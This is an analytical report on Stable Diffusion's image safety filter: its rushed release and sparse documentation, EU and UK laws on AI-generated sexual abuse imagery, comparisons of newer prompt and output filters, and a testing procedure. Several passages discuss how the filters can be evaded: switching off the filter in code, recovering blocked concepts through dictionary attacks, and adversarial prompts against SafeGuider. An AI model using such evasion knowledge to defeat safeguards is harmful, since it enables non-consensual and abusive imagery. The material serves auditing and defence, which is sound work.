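Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 with a controlled release for researchers, and released the model to the public 12 days later. The researchers' version had no safety filter at first. A Diffusers developer added the filter three days before the public release, according to the record of code changes that Rando and colleagues cite.

Rando and colleagues recommend staged releases like this one because a small group can find a model's limitations before the public gets it. But the early users had no filter to examine for about nine of the 12 days. The hurry might also explain why the filter was undocumented and its thresholds look hand-tuned, but this is a guess based on the dates.

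By 29 September, a user had asked on the Diffusers project's issue tracker, "What are the original NSFW concepts used in the safety checker?" The similar request under natolambert's proposed description got no further than a message tagging two other people and asking whether they could add more information.

Rando and colleagues say that when they shared their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. The researchers summarise the reply in two sentences and mention no promise to add concepts or document the existing ones.

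The paper also recommended that developers document the safety measures in future releases and keep a public, regularly updated analysis of known failures, much as the security industry catalogues software flaws. It also recommended having a security policy and naming a contact for people who discover a problem.

The researchers published one missing tool themselves, an online notebook that runs the filter on any picture and shows which concepts a blocked picture matched.

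### What the documentation says now

The model card that CompVis publishes for the filter contains the phrase "More information needed" 27 times. A model card is meant to tell people what a model does, how well it works and where it fails. By 2024, outside researchers had answered several of the questions that this one leaves open:

| Question | The card's answer | What outside researchers had found |
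|---|---|---|
| What does the filter detect? | "NSFW" images | Nudity and sex, but not violence |
| What data did its developers train it on? | More information needed | None beyond CLIP's own training data |
| How well does it perform? | More information needed | An F1 of 0.785 for sexual images in UnsafeBench |
| Whom can one contact about it? | More information needed | No answer |

Rando and colleagues had specifically asked for a contact, but the card's contact entry is blank. Someone who finds a fault in the filter won't learn from the card where to report it, though the developers may have another way of receiving reports.

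Some of the completed entries are of little use. The section on bias and risks mostly quotes OpenAI's model card for CLIP, which describes how CLIP classified faces by race, gender and age. The section doesn't mention violence or the special-care rule. The filter's card states that the filter is meant for the Diffusers library and not for Transformers, another Hugging Face library, but the card's sample code imports the filter from Transformers.

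The developers could have linked to the paper or to LAION's plain list in one line of the card. That might have kept Leu and colleagues from mistakenly stating in 2024 that the concepts were still secret.

The audit also gives some evidence that the filter itself stayed the same. Rando and colleagues analysed the filter in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and Leu and colleagues found that the one in v1.5 worked the same way and also had 17 blocked concepts. The concepts could still have differed, but the number would probably have risen if the developers had responded to the finding by adding concepts for violence.

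### Prompt checks and training-data filters

Some safeguards beyond output filters were already in use when the paper came out, so they can't be responses to it. Rando and colleagues report that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E checked the text of prompts and that OpenAI prohibited realistic pictures of real people. Stable Diffusion did neither.

The old filter, whose concepts date from 2022, also remained in use with newer generators. Published code for running SDXL, a later model from Stability AI, on the hosting service Replicate loads the same safety checker. Replicate also turns on a safety checker by default for people who use Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, through its website. In both cases, developers who connect their own software to Replicate can turn the checker off, so the safeguards depend on the service and its customers as well as on the company that made the model.

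Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any output filter. A user can delete an output filter from their own copy of a model, but they would have to train the model further to add what it never learned.

Developers can use CLIP embeddings for this as well. The chip maker NVIDIA includes a trained classifier head in its software for preparing image collections. The documentation page *NSFW Classifier* gives LAION's detector as the classifier's source. The software saves a score with each picture, and the developer chooses a cut-off and decides what to do with the pictures that score above it.

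NVIDIA's tool continues a design that already existed in 2022, and there is no sign that the company chose it because of the weaknesses in Stable Diffusion's filter. NVIDIA doesn't say which kinds of "unsafe" content the tool detects, and its page gives no error rates or recommended cut-off. NVIDIA advises developers to look at a sample of scores and set their own cut-off.

That choice affects which people appear in the training data. Using a cut-off of 0.7, Leu and colleagues found that LAION's detector wrongly flagged pictures of women far more often than pictures of men. A developer who deleted every flagged picture could therefore remove many harmless photographs of women. A higher cut-off would keep more of them but also let more sexual pictures through.

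LAION published its detector with its image collection LAION-5B but didn't use it to filter the collection, leaving that to the people who downloaded the data. Leu and colleagues report that LAION-5B was later taken offline because it contained thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse. This major change resulted from the content of the training data, not from the discovery of the filter's concepts.

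### The EU ban on AI-generated sexual abuse

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For the first time, the Act makes an image generator's legality depend on whether it has adequate safeguards against such material.

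Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the agreement on the ban to worldwide outrage over nude pictures that Grok had produced of people without their consent. The ban did not come from the research on Stable Diffusion's filter. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026.

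The ban on intimate material covers realistic pictures, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activities, unless that person has explicitly consented. For child sexual abuse material, the amendment uses the definition in an earlier EU directive and makes no exception for consent.

A company that offers an image generator (a "provider") can break the law in two ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text on the website of a non-profit organisation, contains both conditions. The first is that the system is intended to produce the banned material. The second applies to general-purpose generators and has two parts, both of which must be true:

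- The system's design or capabilities make the banned material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The conditions lead to different results for different products:

| Product | Does the ban apply to its provider? |
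|---|---|
| An app made to undress people in photographs without their consent | Yes, because this is its purpose |
| A general image generator that readily produces such pictures and has no safeguards | Yes |
| The same generator with safeguards that reliably prevent them, whose provider also corrects reported misuse | No |
| A generator that can produce them only after significant technical modification | No, unless this is its purpose |

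The rule for people and organisations that use a system ("deployers") is narrower. They break it only if they use the system in order to produce the banned material. Someone who makes harmless pictures with a badly protected generator does not break the ban, and neither does someone who produces a banned picture by accident.

### What the ban requires of a filter

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't prescribe a particular kind of filter. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse requests, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Providers who keep control of a system, for instance because people use it through a website, could also track and report misuse.

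According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification. This standard will probably become stricter as safeguards improve, so a filter that was adequate at a product's release may not stay adequate.

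A provider could comply with these provisions without publishing its filter's blocked concepts. But it would need evidence that the filter works, and a model card with no test results would not provide any. The provider could give this evidence to the authorities without publishing it, so the ban may do little to inform the people who build applications on a filter.

A filter like Stable Diffusion's also doesn't fit the legal definition of intimate material well. Its concepts describe bodies and sex, so it can't detect whether a nude person is identifiable or has consented. A provider who relied on it would have to block realistic nudity in general, including nudes of people who don't exist, which the ban allows. For systems intended to produce intimate pictures, the recitals require more than a filter. Providers of these systems should have a way to collect the depicted person's consent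 and demonstrate it.

The phrase "significant technical modification" matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can switch off the filter with one line of code. That change seems too small to be significant, but neither the article nor the recitals settle the question. If the authorities agree that it is not significant, a removable filter would not be an adequate safeguard by itself, and a provider would also need to change the model, for example by cleaning its training data. Otherwise, the filter might be enough.

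When people get around a safeguard after release, the provider has to take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable for that system and the way it was distributed. The recitals mention open-source releases as an example, so a provider of an open-weight system might be expected to publish a corrected version. The safeguards still have to be adequate when the provider releases the system.

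The law also affects how providers can test their safeguards. To find out whether a generator can produce child sexual abuse material, a tester may have to try to make it. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate compliance testing, but this depends on a defence under national law. A testing company therefore has to check what each country's law allows before testing.

The ban doesn't cover violence, the largest gap that Rando and colleagues found. A picture of a killing or an injured child is covered only if it also contains the banned sexual material. A provider could comply fully and still offer a generator that, like Stable Diffusion, has a filter that doesn't check for violence.

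National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. People can complain to them or go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps from spreading through their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version could clarify whether switching off a filter counts as a significant modification.

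## How can a filter be built and tested so that it does not depend on a secret list?

A filter does not depend on a secret list if it still works after outsiders have learned what it blocks and how it decides. No current design guarantees this, but some contain less for outsiders to discover than others, and developers can test any of them against people who know how it works. A provider that must show a regulator that its safeguards work needs such tests anyway.

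### Five designs compared

| Design | What an outsider can recover | What it covers | Cost | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors on the provider's server | No vectors, only the filter's decisions | The listed concepts | Very low | Read the list, if the provider shares it, and test pictures |
| Trained classifier head | No words. A published copy gives a score for any picture | Whatever the training examples showed | Very low | Test on labelled pictures and examine the training examples |
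| Vision-language model with a written policy | The policy, if it is published or leaks | Anything the policy describes, with uneven accuracy | High for each picture | Read the policy, then test whether the model follows it |
| Separate checks on parts of an image | Depends on the detector | The detector's categories, including small details | Grows with the number of parts | See which part set off the filter |
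| Harmful material removed from training data | No filter to examine, but anyone can test the generator | Whatever the data filter recognised | High, but paid once | Examine the data, or test the generator |

Moving the vectors to a server is the smallest change. It hides the blocked words, but the filter still has the same gaps, and an employee could leak the list. A classifier head avoids that leak because it does not use a list.

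A written policy is the easiest to publish, since builders and regulators can read it. Qu and colleagues' PerspectiveVision showed that a model can learn to flag only the categories it is given. But the model may still apply the policy incorrectly.

Checking parts of an image separately helps catch small unsafe details that a single score can miss, but each extra check is another chance to block a harmless image. Suppose a filter divides an image into 16 parts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless parts. If these errors are independent, it wrongly blocks 1 − 0.999<sup>16</sup>, or about 1.6%, of harmless images. A threshold that works for whole images may therefore be too strict for parts.

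### How well does cleaning the training data work?

Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a test case for this approach because its developers filtered sexual material out of its training data. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang behind ZSInvert) compared it with version 1.4 on four sets of prompts meant to produce sexual pictures, using NudeNet to count exposed body parts. Compared with version 1.4 without its safety filter, version 2.1 produced 48% to 66% fewer, and version 1.4 with the filter on produced 71% to 75% fewer.

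In this test, the removable filter did better than the cleaned data, although Rando and colleagues had expected the opposite. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, also found that version 2.1 produced unsafe pictures for 60% of sexual prompts collected from online communities and for 92% of those from a set built to attack image generators.

These results come from one attempt at cleaning, so they don't show what a more thorough one could achieve. The two versions also use different text encoders, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a generator can learn from whatever the data filter misses. If a collection contains 10 million sexual pictures and the filter misses 10%, a million remain in the training data.

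Cleaning has two advantages over an output filter. Users can't undo it by changing a line of code, and it did little harm to ordinary pictures. On harmless prompts, pictures from version 2.1 (CLIP score 24.53) matched the text almost as well as those from version 1.4 (24.56). Developers can also use both methods together.

### Latent Guard: an editable list of concepts

Latent Guard checks the prompt before the generator makes a picture. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a replacement for lists of forbidden words, which fail when a user describes the same thing in other words. Its owner can add or remove blocked concepts without retraining it.

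The researchers built it as follows:

1. A language model wrote unsafe prompts for each of 578 concepts. It then rewrote each prompt to remove the unsafe concept and keep the rest. For the concept "murder", for example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed".
2. CLIP's text encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, turned the concepts and prompts into embeddings, with a separate one for each token.
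3. A small added network weighted the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept. For "murder", it should give "murdered" more weight than "a man gets". It then combined the tokens into a single embedding.
4. Training moved each unsafe prompt closer to its concept and moved safe prompts and prompts about other concepts further away.

In use, Latent Guard compares the prompt with every concept *c* on the list *C* and blocks it if

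$$\max_{c \in C} \cos(h_c, h_{p,c}) > t$$

where *h<sub>c</sub>* is the embedding of the concept, *h<sub>p,c</sub>* the embedding of the prompt and *t* the threshold. The prompt's embedding has two subscripts because the network weights the tokens differently for each concept. Stable Diffusion's filter, by contrast, compares one fixed image embedding with all its concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 145 concepts that it had not seen in training. Half of the prompts were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method classified correctly:

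| Method | Concept named in the prompt | Synonym used | Concept replaced by an attack program |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden words | 89.5 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Unmodified CLIP similarity | 67.2 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
| Language model asked to judge the prompt | 74.6 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Latent Guard | 86.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 |

The word list was the best method on prompts that named the concept but was useless on those that didn't. Unmodified CLIP similarity, which Stable Diffusion's filter uses to compare images with concepts, was little better than guessing on reworded prompts, so a developer can't make a good prompt filter just by applying that method to text.

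The language model did best against the attack program, but it took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard took about 0.001 seconds with 578 concepts. Checking a million prompts one after another would take the language model about 106 hours and Latent Guard about 17 minutes.

When Latent Guard was trained without the safe rewrites, its AUC on synonyms of the training concepts fell from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC is the chance that the filter scores a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

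Latent Guard correctly classified 79.4% and 70.1% of the prompts in two collections from other researchers. These figures are probably optimistic because Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each collection. Accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9% when they removed half of the concepts from the list, and to 54.8% and 56.1% when they kept only a tenth.

Latent Guard's performance depends heavily on having a complete list, but not on keeping it secret. The list would also be hard to keep secret if the filter were published, because a dictionary attack should work on it as it did on Stable Diffusion's filter. This is an inference that the researchers did not test.

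The tests also did not include an adversary who knew how Latent Guard worked. The attack program in the table targeted CLIP's text encoder and was not designed to evade Latent Guard. Hardening the encoder might help against such attacks, but it can also make stored concepts easier to recover.

### SafeGuider: a classifier for prompt embeddings

SafeGuider has no list of concepts. CLIP's text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the embedding at that position summarises the whole text. SafeGuider passes that embedding's 768 numbers through a small neural network, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores 0.5 or less counts as unsafe.

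Qi and colleagues collected 19,860 prompts and trained the network on about 80% of them. The collection had 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 unsafe prompts in natural language and 2,000 unsafe prompts containing seemingly meaningless strings. The unsafe prompts covered seven categories, including violence, hate speech and self-harm. To add a category, an owner would need to collect examples and retrain the network.

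SafeGuider tries to repair an unsafe prompt instead of refusing it. It measures how much each token lowers the safety score, then searches for a set of tokens to remove. The shortened prompt must have a safety score of at least 0.8 and a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The generator then makes a picture from the shortened prompt.

The comparison below uses prompts from collections that were not part of SafeGuider's training:

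| Filter | Unsafe sexual prompts missed (%) | Harmless prompts blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0 | 1.0 |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 40.3 | 0.6 |
| GuardT2I | 25.5 | 47.7 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0 | 35.1 |
| SafeGuider, detection step | 5.5 | 0.2 |

The two filters with the next-lowest miss rates blocked more than a third of harmless prompts, so comparing misses alone would make them look much better than they are. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Stable Diffusion's filter, which checks the picture, because letting through a harmless picture still counted as a miss if the prompt was unsafe.

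Detection worked better than repair. On the unsafe prompts in the table, SafeGuider's repaired versions led to 83% fewer exposed body parts, while refusing every flagged prompt would have blocked about 95% of these prompts. Repair also took longer. On the researchers' system, generating a picture took 65 seconds and detection added 0.04 seconds, while the complete system took about 77 seconds on average.

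Qi and colleagues also tested adversaries who had full knowledge of the image generator and SafeGuider. A prompt succeeded if it passed the check and produced a picture that NudeNet flagged. At most 1.84% of the adversaries' prompts succeeded, compared with 0.46% of prompts not adapted to SafeGuider and 87.22% without any defence. In one setting, 7.34% of the prompts passed the check, but most of them produced harmless pictures.

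This is much better evidence than a test in which the attacker knows nothing about the defence, but the sample was small. The published percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, so 1.84% would be only four successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.6%. The test also covered only nudity, and NudeNet, which makes many errors, may have missed some successes. The researchers were attacking their own system, and outsiders who try other methods could do better.

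### Disciplined Diffusion: comparison with safe and harmful examples

A prompt can resemble a forbidden concept because of one word and still be harmless. Disciplined Diffusion tries to avoid mistaking such prompts for harmful ones by comparing each prompt with both harmful and harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues published it as a preprint in May 2026.

A small network first adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The system then finds the 11 closest harmful and 11 closest safe examples in a stored collection. A second network turns the distances to the two groups into a safety score. In one case, a non-sexual prompt's closest harmful match was an explicit example that shared a verb with it. The system correctly let the prompt through because it compared the prompt with all 22 examples.

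An owner can add examples by encoding them, without retraining either network. Testing words from a simple list would probably recover less from this collection of whole prompts than it did from Stable Diffusion's filter, though someone with the stored embeddings could still look for the prompts' subjects.

If a prompt seems unsafe, the system generates a picture but doesn't show it to the user yet. It divides the picture's compressed representation into a grid and adds noise to one patch at a time. For the patch in row *i* and column *j*, it calculates

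$$\Delta_{ij} = \max(0,\; S(x, r) - S(x_{ij}, r))$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the picture with noise in that patch, *r* is a weighted average of the closest harmful examples, and *S* measures similarity. A large Δ means that adding noise to the patch made the picture less similar to the harmful examples, so the patch probably contains harmful content. The system blurs such patches and leaves the rest unchanged.

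For example, suppose the whole picture has a similarity of 0.25 to the harmful examples. If noise in a background patch leaves the similarity at 0.25, Δ is 0 and the patch stays. If noise in another patch lowers it to 0.18, Δ is 0.07 and the system may blur that patch. An automatic threshold, set for each picture, separates high values of Δ from low ones. The method decodes one extra picture per patch, or 64 for an 8 × 8 grid, but only for flagged prompts.

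On four sets of prompts meant to produce nudity, Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in pictures generated without a defense. SafeGen, a system that changes the generator itself, removed 92.7% to 99.4%. Pictures from harmless prompts matched their text almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 24.45 compared with 24.56.

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution:

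- For one set of prompts, the main results give a removal rate of 99.5%, but a later test of the system's components gives 92.8% for the complete system.
- After the system had blurred the pictures, Stable Diffusion's safety filter still classed 14% to 20% of the results as harmful at the chosen setting.
- The paper says that the system blurs unsafe regions, but it also describes results in which naked figures have become fully clothed. Blurring can't do that.
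- According to the published rule, raising the safety threshold should flag more prompts. In the results, it flagged fewer.

The last problem may be a simple mistake in describing the score, but an owner who followed the paper could adjust the filter in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that returning an edited picture gives attackers less information than a refusal does. They did not test this with an attacker who knew the defence, since all the attack prompts came from earlier work. An attacker with their own copy of the system could also read the safety score directly, whatever picture the system returned.

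| | Latent Guard | SafeGuider | Disciplined Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a category | Add a concept | Retrain with new examples | Add encoded examples |
| Response to an unsafe prompt | Refuse | Remove words from the prompt | Blur parts of the picture |
| Success rate of adversaries who knew the defence | Not tested | At most 1.84%, in the developers' own test | Not tested |

All three decide from the prompt whether to act, and none checks the finished picture. A service would still need an output filter in case they wrongly accept a prompt.

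### A test procedure for a filter's owner

These steps apply to any of the designs:

1. **Map the policy to categories.** For every rule in the written policy, note which concept, classifier or instruction is supposed to enforce it. A rule with nothing next to it is a coverage gap, as a rule against gore would have been for Stable Diffusion's filter.
2. **Collect test pictures for each category.** Include harmful pictures, harmless ones that look similar and ordinary ones. Have several people label them and record where they disagree. Use at least one source that had no part in the filter's training, and include pictures from the generator that the filter will check.
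3. **Measure misses and false blocks separately.** Report both for each category, and compare false blocks for groups such as women, men, children and people with different skin tones. Give the number of pictures along with each percentage.
4. **Vary the threshold.** Run the filter at several settings and record both kinds of error at each. Choose a setting with one set of pictures and measure the final error rates on another, so that the threshold doesn't merely suit the pictures used to choose it.
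5. **Test with full knowledge.** Give a separate team the list, the code and the scores, and let them look for failures within the law. If the results are much worse than in the ordinary test, the filter was relying on secrecy.
6. **Retest after every change.** This includes a new generator, encoder, concept, threshold or policy wording. Keep one fixed set of pictures for comparison and add new ones regularly.

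The number of pictures in the third step depends on the precision the owner needs. To measure a miss rate *m* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the owner needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, m(1-m)}{e^2}$$

harmful pictures. For a miss rate near 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is about 860 pictures. The owner needs that many in each category, since an overall rate can hide a category in which the filter misses almost everything.

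When retesting, the owner should compare decisions on individual pictures as well as the totals. An update might wrongly block 40 harmless pictures that the old version had allowed and release 35 that it had blocked. The number of blocked pictures would rise by only five, although 75 decisions had changed.

### A worked case: one million pictures

Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 pictures, of which 0.5% are unsafe. Its filter misses 10% of the unsafe pictures and blocks 1.12% of the safe ones. The 1.12% comes from an audit by Leu and colleagues, in which Stable Diffusion's filter flagged that share of photographs without people. The other rates are invented.

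| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Safe | 11,144 | 983,856 | 995,000 |
| Total | 15,644 | 984,356 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 15,644 blocked pictures are unsafe, a precision of about 29%, even though the filter classifies almost 99% of all pictures correctly.

The false-block rate strongly affects this result. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion's filter blocked 0.57% of pictures from one set of harmless prompts and 2.32% from another. The service would wrongly block about 5,700 pictures at the lower rate, with a precision of 44%, and about 23,100 at the higher rate, with a precision of 16%.

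Precision also depends on what users request. If 5% of the pictures were unsafe instead of 0.5%, the same filter would have a precision of about 81%. So an owner can't use precision to compare filters on two services with different users.

Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. With invented rates for two further settings, the results might be:

| Setting | Unsafe pictures missed | Safe pictures blocked | Precision |
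|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (misses 5%, wrongly blocks 2.5%) | 250 | 24,875 | 16% |
| Original (misses 10%, wrongly blocks 1.12%) | 500 | 11,144 | 29% |
| Lenient (misses 20%, wrongly blocks 0.4%) | 1,000 | 3,980 | 50% |

Moving from the original setting to the strict one catches 250 more unsafe pictures but wrongly blocks 13,731 more safe ones, about 55 for each extra unsafe picture caught. An owner might accept that trade-off for sexual pictures of children but not for mild adult nudity, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

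A second, more accurate check can reduce the false blocks at little cost. At the $20 per 1,000 pictures that Qu and colleagues paid for GPT-4V, checking every picture would cost $20,000, while checking only the 15,644 blocked ones would cost about $313. But checking only the blocked pictures would not catch the 500 that the filter missed, because they would never reach the second check.

The owner also can't easily measure misses by reviewing pictures that passed. Only 500 of those 984,356 pictures are unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 40% chance of containing any. Finding ten would take a sample of roughly 20,000 on average. The procedure therefore uses a labelled collection with many harmful pictures.

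### Legal limits on testing for child sexual abuse material

A developer can't legally collect or generate test pictures for every category. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In November 2025, PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable for making such images even to test a model's safety.

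The Act introduces a defence for testing, but it doesn't cover every developer. It lets the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, permit "relevant organisations" to possess generators of child sexual abuse images for an appropriate purpose. The factsheet gives the example of testing what the models can do in order to prevent future crime. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Home Office minister Lord Hanson describing a defence for "authorised persons" when the bill was before Parliament. Good intentions are therefore not enough, and a company should check that the necessary regulations are in force and authorise its particular test.

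The government's testing plans covered extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

The Act separately makes it a crime to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator for child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says this offence targets people who optimise models for that purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. That assurance concerns the models and doesn't permit a developer to make illegal images with an ordinary generator.

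These rules apply only in the United Kingdom. In the EU, testers depend on defences in each country's law.

An owner without authorisation can still test parts of a filter. Tests with ordinary, lawful pictures of children show whether the special-care vectors match them and how often the filter blocks them. Engineers can also test the decision rule without pictures by entering made-up similarity scores. For Stable Diffusion's filter, this would show that a special-care match makes the other tests stricter, unless a developer has raised the starting adjustment to 0.01 or more.

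None of these tests measures how many abuse images the filter would miss. Only an organisation with legal authority to handle such material can measure that directly, so a filter owner without that authority should report the miss rate as unknown.
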